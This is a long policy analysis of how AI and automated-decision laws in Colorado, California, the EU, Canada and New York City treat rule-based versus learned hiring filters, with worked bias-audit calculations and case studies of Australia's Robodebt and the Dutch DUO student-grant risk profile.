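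The department's examples suggest that it considered simple cut-offs to be covered by the law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in the August draft that accompanied the notice, gives the example of covered technology that finds a home buyer's income is above a grant programme's $75,000 limit. The organisation must tell the buyer that the limit was an automatic reason for denial. In another example, an employer rejects a job applicant before the interview stage because the application lacks five years of work history and details of current professional licences. Later drafts replaced this one, but the examples come from the office that will enforce the law.

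Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to confirm that the law does not cover eligibility thresholds and if-then cut-off rules, because such tools "exercise no discretion of their own". This narrower reading would exempt the second version of the filter from the law.

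The argument is somewhat persuasive for the licence rule, because the clinics can't legally employ unlicensed nurses, so there is no discretion to replace. That reason doesn't apply to the gap rule, because managers could have judged each gap on its merits but instead decided once, for everyone, when they wrote the rule. The argument would also apply to a trained model that always gives the same score to the same application, since it has no more discretion than a written rule, yet Crenshaw's proposed exclusion covers only criteria that people set in advance.

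### When a person also looks

The recruiter's review raises a separate problem for any law that depends on a tool's role, and Colorado deals with it through a presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), by a recruiting consultant, describes the rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November. They presume that a score or ranking influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who just hires the top name on the list cannot.

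Crenshaw had objected to an earlier version, which applied when the output matched the outcome. A good reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree, so agreement is weak evidence that one influenced the other. But the employer knows what its reviewer did and the applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to make the employer produce the evidence. According to Staney, that evidence can include the reviewer's expertise, authority and time to look at other information.

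Under Standard 1 in the August notice, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had actually relied on another documented and consistently applied factor, "such as a GPA cut-off" (a minimum average grade). Crenshaw reports that the October draft also accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs. The clinics could then argue that an applicant lost out because of the gap rule, whatever the model's output. But if software applies the gap rule, its output also comes from automated decision-making technology. The defence makes sense only if a person applied the cut-off, or if the cut-off is outside the law for some other reason. Staney does not mention cut-offs when describing the evidence accepted under the adopted rules.

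The presumption helps to decide whether the score influenced the recruiter's choice among the 60 finalists. Neither the presumption nor the recruiter's review, however careful, matters for the clinics' other 940 applicants, who have already lost their chance. It is clear without the presumption that the score excluded an applicant who got 69.

The adopted rules are not yet final, and their practical effect is uncertain. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses get 60 days to correct violations. Staney also reports that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

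California's privacy regulations include human review in their definition. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, a system qualifies only if it uses computation to "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply with the regulations' provisions on automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

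No person is involved in this sense when either version of the filter rejects the 940. Managers wrote the rules, but the test requires somebody to review the output. To take the ranking step out of scope, a recruiter would have to assess the 540 applicants the model rejected. At five minutes each, that would take 45 hours, which is much of the work the company bought the software to avoid.

California's regulations also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or personal data on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado has no such minimum and includes nonprofits. California requires businesses to offer an opt-out or appeal, but Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. A licence check could plausibly qualify, but a filter based on two years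 out of work seems much less likely to, because it is hard to see how that gap measures a nurse's ability.

### SCHUFA and decisions split between companies

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The article does not distinguish between written and learned logic. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities give the example of speeding fines based purely on camera evidence, which need no profile of the driver and no trained model. The GDPR's preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention, so both versions of the filter fall under the article.

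The word "solely" gives companies a reason to divide a decision between them. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scored a woman's likelihood of repaying, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

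In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The judges worried that if only the lender were treated as making a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because Article 22 wouldn't cover the agency that understood the score and the lender would owe an explanation without having the information to give it.

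Suppose a software vendor scores the nurses and the clinics automatically reject everyone below 70. By the same reasoning, the vendor is making decisions about the 540, although a court would have to extend the judgment from credit to hiring. The judgment matters less if the clinics run the model themselves, because they are then responsible for both the score and the rejection. It also does not define "strongly". If a recruiter follows the vendor's ranking in 95% of cases, that might show that the score determines the outcome or only that the recruiter usually agrees with it. Colorado handles the same difficulty with a presumption.

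Article 22 still allows some fully automated decisions, including those necessary for entering into a contract, if the company provides safeguards such as access to a human reviewer. According to the guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make a shortlist. An employer with 1,000 applications would have a weaker case that automation is necessary.

### Definitions that include written rules

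Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making names "rules-based systems" alongside regression, machine learning and neural networks, so a filter's technique doesn't affect whether it is covered. The directive applies to technology that assists or replaces human judgement, so the filter would still be in scope if a recruiter made the final choice. It binds federal institutions, not private clinics. A 2023 change extended it to internal services such as hiring, and the government last amended it in June 2025. A federal department that used either version of the filter to hire nurses would have to complete an impact assessment.

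That assessment sorts systems into four levels, and the duties increase with the level. A simple eligibility check can therefore fall under the directive and have few duties, which answers the common objection that broad definitions impose heavy requirements on trivial software.

California's civil rights regulations on employment, in force since 1 October 2025, are similarly broad. They explain how existing discrimination law applies to computational processes that make or facilitate decisions about jobs, including processes that use algorithms, AI or machine learning. They define an algorithm as a set of rules or instructions that a computer follows, so the gap rule could raise a discrimination problem even without the model. If the rule excludes many more women than men, for example because more women leave work to care for children, the company may have to show that the job requires it.

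The table shows how each law would probably treat the filter's effect on the 940 rejected applicants. For Canada, the employer is a federal department.

| Law | Version | With the model | Written rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Rules of April 2023 | Covered | Not covered |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Covered | Probably not covered |
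| Colorado's 2026 law | Takes effect January 2027; enforcement on hold | Covered | Covered, though business groups object |
| California's privacy regulations | Duties from January 2027 | Covered if the company is large enough | Covered if the company is large enough |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In application since May 2018; SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 | Covered | Covered |
| California's civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Covered | Covered |
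| Canada's directive | Amended June 2025 | Covered | Covered |

### What each kind of test misses

Technique tests miss harm from rules that people wrote. Under New York's law, the company could replace its model with the eight-year requirement and never need a bias audit, even if the new rule excluded more people from some groups than the model had. To avoid the audit dishonestly, a company could also train a model and copy its weights into a points table. The table should still count because a computer identified the weights, but as with the credit scorecards, the finished table wouldn't show where they came from.

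There is still a reason to single out learned models, because a model trained on past hires may favour people who resemble them in ways that nobody chose or noticed. A duty to examine training data also makes no sense for a fixed rule, which has no training data. Anyone who sees the gap rule can object to it, but rejected applicants rarely see it, so Colorado's proposal to make employers disclose automatic reasons for denial would be useful even when no model is involved.

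Removing the ranking model may not remove machine learning either. Applications arrive as free text, and the written rules depend on whether a person has a licence and when each job ended. If a language model extracts those facts and misreads a date, the gap rule will reject the wrong person. New York's rules exclude tools that merely "translate or transcribe existing text", for example by converting a file, but include tools that categorise a résumé by its keywords. A tool that fills in a "licensed" field falls between the two. Colorado exempts tools that people use solely to organise information for human review. That exemption wouldn't apply here because the extracted facts go straight to a rule.

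Tests based on a tool's role can catch all of this, but companies can also redesign the role. They can give the score less formal weight or add a reviewer who nearly always agrees with it. California's three-part test and Colorado's evidence requirement make a token reviewer less useful.

A company could also use the model earlier, to choose who sees the job advertisement, and then show a recruiter every licensed nurse who applies. The model could then affect who gets hired without rejecting any applicant. New York's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so people who never saw the advertisement aren't candidates. Colorado's law excludes advertising from the decisions it covers, but California's civil rights regulations do cover targeted job advertisements.

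Tests based on a system's role cover so much software that legislators add exemptions, which can depend on the technique the software uses. Colorado's General Assembly exempted spreadsheets that require human analysis, but only if they don't use machine learning or language models. A spreadsheet that helps a clerk sort nurses is exempt if an ordinary formula calculates the numbers, but not if a trained model supplies them.

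## New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires hiring tools to undergo a yearly bias audit, which compares how often people of different sexes and races advance. If the tool is a model inside a longer pipeline, the result can depend on whether the auditor counts everyone who applied or only the people who reached the model.

### The required calculation

The employer, or the vendor that sells the tool, hires the auditor. Under the rules of the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the auditor cannot be anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial stake in either.

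The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records, but the rules set no minimum. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data, which may be artificial. The published summary must then explain where the test data came from.

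For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = people in the group who moved forward / people in the group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In an example from the rules, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women move forward. The rates are 48% and 47%, so women have an impact ratio of 0.979. No racial group in the example has a ratio below 0.84, but Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789. Only 7 of the 17 women in that group moved forward, and if one more had, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors can leave out the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, if they give a reason and still publish the group's size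 and selection rate.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, each group's numbers, rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of the rules' examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the law would still let the employer use it. Readers often compare the ratios with 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule, a US federal guideline under which agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the guideline and adds that it is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

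### Where the count starts

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for a job. Written rules screen them first, and a model then chooses among those who pass.

| | Women | Men | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 500 | 500 | |
| Passed the written rules | 300 (60%) | 400 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Selected by the model, out of those who passed | 150 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Selected, out of all who applied | 150 (30%) | 200 (40%) | 0.75 |

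An audit of the model alone (a component audit) finds a ratio of 1.00. An audit of the whole pipeline (an end-to-end audit) finds 0.75, which is below four-fifths. Both figures are correct because the model selects women and men at the same rate, but 200 of the women never reach it.

New York's rules do not make clear which figure an audit must report. They suggest dividing by everyone "who applied for a position", which gives 0.75. But the audit is supposed to measure the tool's impact, and New York's rules define historical data as records of the tool's use to assess candidates. A vendor whose model receives only the 700 people who passed the fixed rules has no records of the other 300. If the vendor supplies the data, as in the example in New York's rules, the audit will probably report 1.00.

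A pipeline's overall ratio can also fall below 0.8 when no single stage's ratio does. Suppose the rules pass 68% of women and 80% of men, a ratio of 0.85, and the model then selects 45% of the remaining women and 50% of the remaining men, a ratio of 0.90. Of the original 500 in each group, 153 women and 200 men are selected, so the overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.765. Three stages with a ratio of 0.92 each would give an overall ratio of about 0.78.

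The audit can also miss rules applied after the model. For a tool that only produces scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median, instead of a selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues call this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose half of the 600 applicants whom the clinics' model scored were women. If 150 women and 150 men scored above the median, the audit would report a ratio of 1.0. But if only 20 women and 40 men reached the cut-off, the ratio there would be 0.5.

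### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, a few months after the city began enforcing the law in July. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice about the tool. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

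The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Whether the law covers a tool depends partly on how much weight the employer gives its output, so one employer may need an audit while another using the same model doesn't. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it. An employer with no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be violating the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them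 for jobs in New York City.

This discretion probably also made the published results look better. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, but employers with bad results had good reason not to post them. A low ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing over discrimination, while the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer in the city took down a report with ratios below 0.8, but Wright and colleagues couldn't find out why.

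Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a report often contains dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the report to be included in the 53%.

Missing data make all these figures less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom were selected, and *x* people are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

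s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

In the city's example with 1,181 women, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were women, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. By the same method, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the people with missing data can't all belong to every group at once. If they had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

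About 16% of the reports used test data, which can be worse than missing data. Some auditors made up the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their audits measured that function instead of the hiring tool.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

On 2 December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had relied mainly on complaints, but Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that it received only two about these tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Even a working hotline would probably have received few complaints, because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved.

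The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The fullest public summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits. According to them, the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

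The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed faults in the audits it read, but not how many employers wrongly decided they needed no audit.

In its response, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because the department waited for complaints while its hotline misdirected them. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and it promised closer reviews that could include interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, or to create a process for finding violations without them.

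The city has since given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among the priorities of the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine. Hoodline describes a bill that would create an AI oversight office within the department, with an online complaint portal. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. These measures may expose more violations, but employers still make the initial decision about whether the audit law covers their tools.

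### Auditing the model or the whole pipeline

A basic component audit needs the model's outputs and the sex and race of the people it assessed. A vendor can collect these from many employers at once, which keeps the cost down. Much of the work is also routine. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to run the tests the law requires.

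Pooling records across employers also reduces the effect of chance. If a process selected 60 people at random from 500 women and 500 men, one sex would have an impact ratio below 0.8 about 35% of the time. But a pooled audit may reveal little about any one employer. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit, and several companies' reports contained identical figures.

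An auditor can't learn why a model favours one group just by counting its outputs. Gerchick and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors could run their own tests without seeing the vendor's secret parameters. New York's rules don't guarantee this kind of access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave open how auditors access the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The law also places its duties on employers, who usually lease their tools and can't give an auditor access to their inner workings.

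An end-to-end audit requires less from the vendor and much more from the employer. The auditor needs a record of every application, including those the first rule rejected, along with the rules and cut-offs in force at the time and the recruiters' decisions. Several companies' software may hold these records, and someone has to match them person by person. The employer also has to ask for applicants' sex and race before the first rule runs, and some people won't answer. Because each employer has its own rules, employers can't easily share the cost of an audit or pool their data.

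Vendors can fairly object that an end-to-end ratio counts the effects of the employer's rules against their model. Employers can object that they aren't free to change some of those rules. The clinics, for example, can't drop their licence rule even if it causes a low ratio.

The total can also hide two biases that cancel out. Suppose the rules again pass 300 women and 400 men, but the model now selects 60% of the women and 45% of the men. Then 180 of each get through and the overall ratio is 1.0, although the rules disadvantage women and the model disadvantages men. US law doesn't accept a balanced total as a complete defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not justify a test that disproportionately excluded Black candidates by pointing to the final promotion figures.

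The objection to component audits seems more serious, because the employer decides what counts as the component. If the employer moves a criterion from the model into a written rule, the audit result may improve while the same people remain disadvantaged. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine tools as part of the full hiring process, including other tools and human decisions.

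If the employer records how many people from each group enter and leave every stage, the auditor can use the same counts to calculate the ratio for each stage and for the whole pipeline. In the first example, the auditor would find both the ratio of 0.75 and the rules that caused it. The main extra work is keeping records of the people whom the early rules reject, which New York's rules do not clearly require.

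## Harm from rules alone: Australia's Robodebt and Dutch student-grant checks

In one of the hiring examples, the written rules rather than the model put women at a disadvantage. Two government systems are stronger evidence that rules alone can cause harm, because neither had a learned component. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients without a legal basis. Dutch officials wrote a scoring table to help choose which students to check for fraud, and it disproportionately flagged students whose families came from outside Europe.

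### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. Its central rule was to spread the income an employer had reported for a long period, often a whole year, evenly over the fortnights (two-week periods) in it. But under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight, so that they get help when they have little or no income.

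Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and has no work in the other 13. She claims benefits only while out of work, and correctly reports earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The program divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Assume, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and that it falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. The woman was entitled to A$600 in each fortnight without work, and she received it. On an income of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only

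600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200.

The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in all. Robodebt's 10% penalty raises the bill to A$5,720, although she owes nothing.

### Removing the human checks

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), a mismatch was then only a reason to look more closely. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

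Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves. They received a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference between the two sets of records. The program averaged their income if they didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or confirmed the employer's figure. They weren't warned that confirming the figure would have this effect. The woman in the example could have received a debt notice because she truthfully confirmed that she earned A$26,000.

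The government planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to base most debts on averages. By late January 2017 it had used averages for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. People sometimes needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

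Some errors were ordinary software faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name didn't match. Fixing these faults would not have helped the woman in the example, because in her case the program did what its designers intended.

### Findings and settlements

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The judge also noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt claim.

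The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015, ministers received a document relaying advice that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet soon afterwards left out averaging and falsely stated that officials would not change how they assessed income.

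Anton van den Hengel, a professor who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, argued that the scheme involved no AI, "just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" (Centre for Augmented Reasoning, *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less*, 2023). He is right about where the mistake came from, but the scale mattered too. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. The title's claim that Robodebt needed more AI is less convincing. An annual income total doesn't show when a person worked, so a trained model with only that figure would also have had to guess.

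The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019 and announced refunds in 2020. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to the law. Two claimants applied in 2024 to appeal against the settlement, and the parties agreed on a new one in 2025. The new settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, requires the government to pay up to another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

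Most claimants can choose either an individual assessment or a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category. Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, October 2026 update). Payments for individual assessments should start in mid-2028. The New Daily (2026) puts the programme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

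### A scoring table for Dutch students

Dutch students receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. In 2024, vocational students living away from home got €296.51 a month, compared with €90.85 for those living with their parents. Some students claimed the larger grant while still living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO, the government agency that pays the grants, gave each recipient a risk score to help decide whom to investigate.

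Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, published the full calculation:

risk score = education factor × (age-and-distance points + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those who lived closer to their parents got more age-and-distance points. The adjustment could add up to 30 points, based on records of the student's age and how long they had lived away from home. A score of 60 to 79 meant high risk, and 80 or more meant very high risk.

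Two 21-year-olds who live three kilometres from their parents and have no adjustment both get 65 points for age and distance. A student at the lowest vocational levels would then score 1.2 × 65 = 78, which is high risk, while one at university would score 0.8 × 65 = 52, which is medium risk.

The designers chose these numbers themselves instead of training a model to set them. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), they relied on their "experiences" and "common sense", and DUO never evaluated the profile.

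Caseworkers looked mainly at students in the top three risk categories, but the score did not decide who lost the grant. Caseworkers also applied further criteria. They were more likely to choose a student who lived with a relative or in a crowded home, and tended to exclude students who lived alone or in student housing. Contractors then visited without notice and could ask a student to open cupboards or show clothing. They made about 24,000 visits between 2012 and 2022.

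A 2011 change in the law had also made it easier to find against students, because DUO only had to show that a student plausibly did not live at the registered address. The student then had to repay about €2,000 for each year of the larger grant and could be fined up to half the overpayment for a first offence.

### What the audits found

In June 2023, journalists reported on 376 students who had challenged DUO's decisions with the help of lawyers. The lawyers said 367 of the students had a migration background. This was weak evidence by itself because the sample included only students who had found one of 32 lawyers, but it led the education minister to commission outside research.

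The first results came out in March 2024 and confirmed the bias. The researchers had relied on surnames and estimates because reliable figures on students' backgrounds weren't available, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The non-profit Algorithm Audit repeated the analysis in May with data from the national statistics office. The minister told parliament that the new results suggested the bias was "even more pronounced".

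Holstege and colleagues, several of them from Algorithm Audit, later examined the same case with a clustering program. It grouped students by education, age and distance from their parents to find groups that the table rated high risk at different rates. The program had no information about migration background, which the researchers added afterwards using national statistics for each combination of the three facts. They counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The 2014 results exclude students whose distance from their parents was unknown.

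| Group | Students | Rated high or very high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

These figures imply that about 35% of the students with a non-European migration background were in the group with the highest risk ratings, compared with about 12% of the other students. The table did not use students' origin, but education, age and distance were all correlated with it.

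The figures measure suspicion rather than fraud, so they don't rule out that students whom the table rated as high risk also broke the rules more often. DUO had little basis for claiming this, because the researchers had outcomes for only 3,179 students, all of whom DUO had reviewed. A model trained on those cases would have learned from DUO's choices about whom to check. Replacing the table with machine learning could therefore have preserved the bias and made it harder to see.

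The caseworkers were another source of bias. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* cites a finding that, as early as 2010, DUO knew its employees mainly chose vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. That was before the scoring table existed. Removing the table would not have been enough to end the bias if the same people had kept choosing whom to visit.

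The minister stopped using the profile in June 2023 and told DUO to choose students at random. In March 2024 the government acknowledged and apologised for indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In November it promised to reverse every decision based on the profile and compensate the students. Holstege and colleagues put the cost of the plan at €61 million. Privacy-Web reports that the Dutch privacy regulator also concluded that DUO had no objective justification for treating students differently. The ministry still planned to bring back some form of risk-based selection.

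### Would either system count as AI?

Robodebt would almost certainly fall outside the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people. DUO's table is slightly harder to classify because it turned officials' beliefs about fraud into software, and the Act covers some systems that encode expert knowledge. But the table only looked up a few numbers and combined them by a fixed formula, so it was much closer to basic data processing than to an expert system.

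Amnesty International considers it unclear whether the Act would cover such an algorithm. Holstege and colleagues list the Act among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling, but that is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for human-written rules. If DUO had used a decision tree to derive the same table from past checks, no student's score would have changed, but the case for calling the algorithm AI would be much stronger.

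Definitions that ignore how the software was built cover both systems better. A Canadian federal department that used either one would have to follow Canada's directive, which names rules-based systems. Article 22 of the GDPR, on solely automated decisions, would fit a European version of Robodebt well because Robodebt raised most of its debts without human review.

Article 22 applies less clearly to DUO because caseworkers chose whom to visit and made the final decision. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, the score might itself count as a decision if the caseworkers relied on it heavily. A court would also have to accept that the score had a significant effect on the student. Amnesty International found too little information to say whether DUO had complied with the article.

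### Is existing law enough?

AI laws don't have to cover every harmful program, because other laws still apply. Social security law already made Robodebt's averaging unlawful, and equality law already prohibited DUO's indirect discrimination. This is a good argument against stretching the definition of AI, but a much weaker argument that existing law gave people enough protection.

| | Robodebt | DUO's risk profile |
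|---|---|---|
| Early internal warning | Late 2014, about averaging | 2010, about biased selection by staff |
| Start | 2015 | 2012 |
| End | November 2019 | June 2023 |
| Court ruling against the method | November 2019 | October 2024 |
| Compensation | Settlements approved in 2021 and 2026 | Announced in 2024 |

In Australia, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because an average could not prove that a debt existed. The department complied in each case but kept using averages for everyone else. An appeal might have produced a ruling with wider effect, but the department did not file one, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions. When Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. The court declared that averaging was not enough to prove a debt only in a second case,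 Amato.

Independent oversight also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the scheme in 2017. Officials first provided a new legal opinion that supported averaging. They handed over the 2014 warning only when pressed, and gave a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers cited the Ombudsman's report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

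Dutch students brought almost 1,500 court cases over about a decade and won a quarter. But Amnesty International found no sign that the courts had investigated the profile for discrimination before October 2024, when a district court annulled a decision because of it. A student could argue about whether they lived at an address without ever learning why DUO had chosen to check it. Statistical bias also can't be detected from one person's file, because that requires comparing thousands of students. DUO could have requested such a comparison years earlier, but journalists eventually got the profile stopped.

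Existing law therefore provided good grounds for condemning these systems but did little to help anyone find them. A duty to test for bias before use, and regularly afterwards, would probably have exposed the problem with DUO's table. Whether a similar duty would have stopped Robodebt is less certain, because officials who kept any mention of averaging out of a Cabinet proposal might also have written a reassuring risk assessment. Publishing the rule would have been more useful, because outsiders could have worked through an example like the one above and seen the mistake.

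These duties can be imposed without an AI law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, whatever technique the software uses. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how their systems work, give people a clear way to seek review, and release business rules and algorithms for independent scrutiny. The commission also recommended considering a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

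The main objection to such a broad law is that it would cover harmless calculations. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report, quotes official guidance that uses the term even for a program that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. Duties that increase with a system's impact, as in Canada's directive, would solve this. A program that calculates a small fee may need only a published formula and a way to correct errors, while one used to claim thousands of dollars from a welfare recipient should also need a human check.

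Australia has moved slowly. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023, and consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. Meanwhile, individual laws still authorise automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department has counted 46 of them. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises officials that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. This should make Robodebt's legal mistake harder to repeat, but a rule authorised by parliament can still be unfair or inaccurate.

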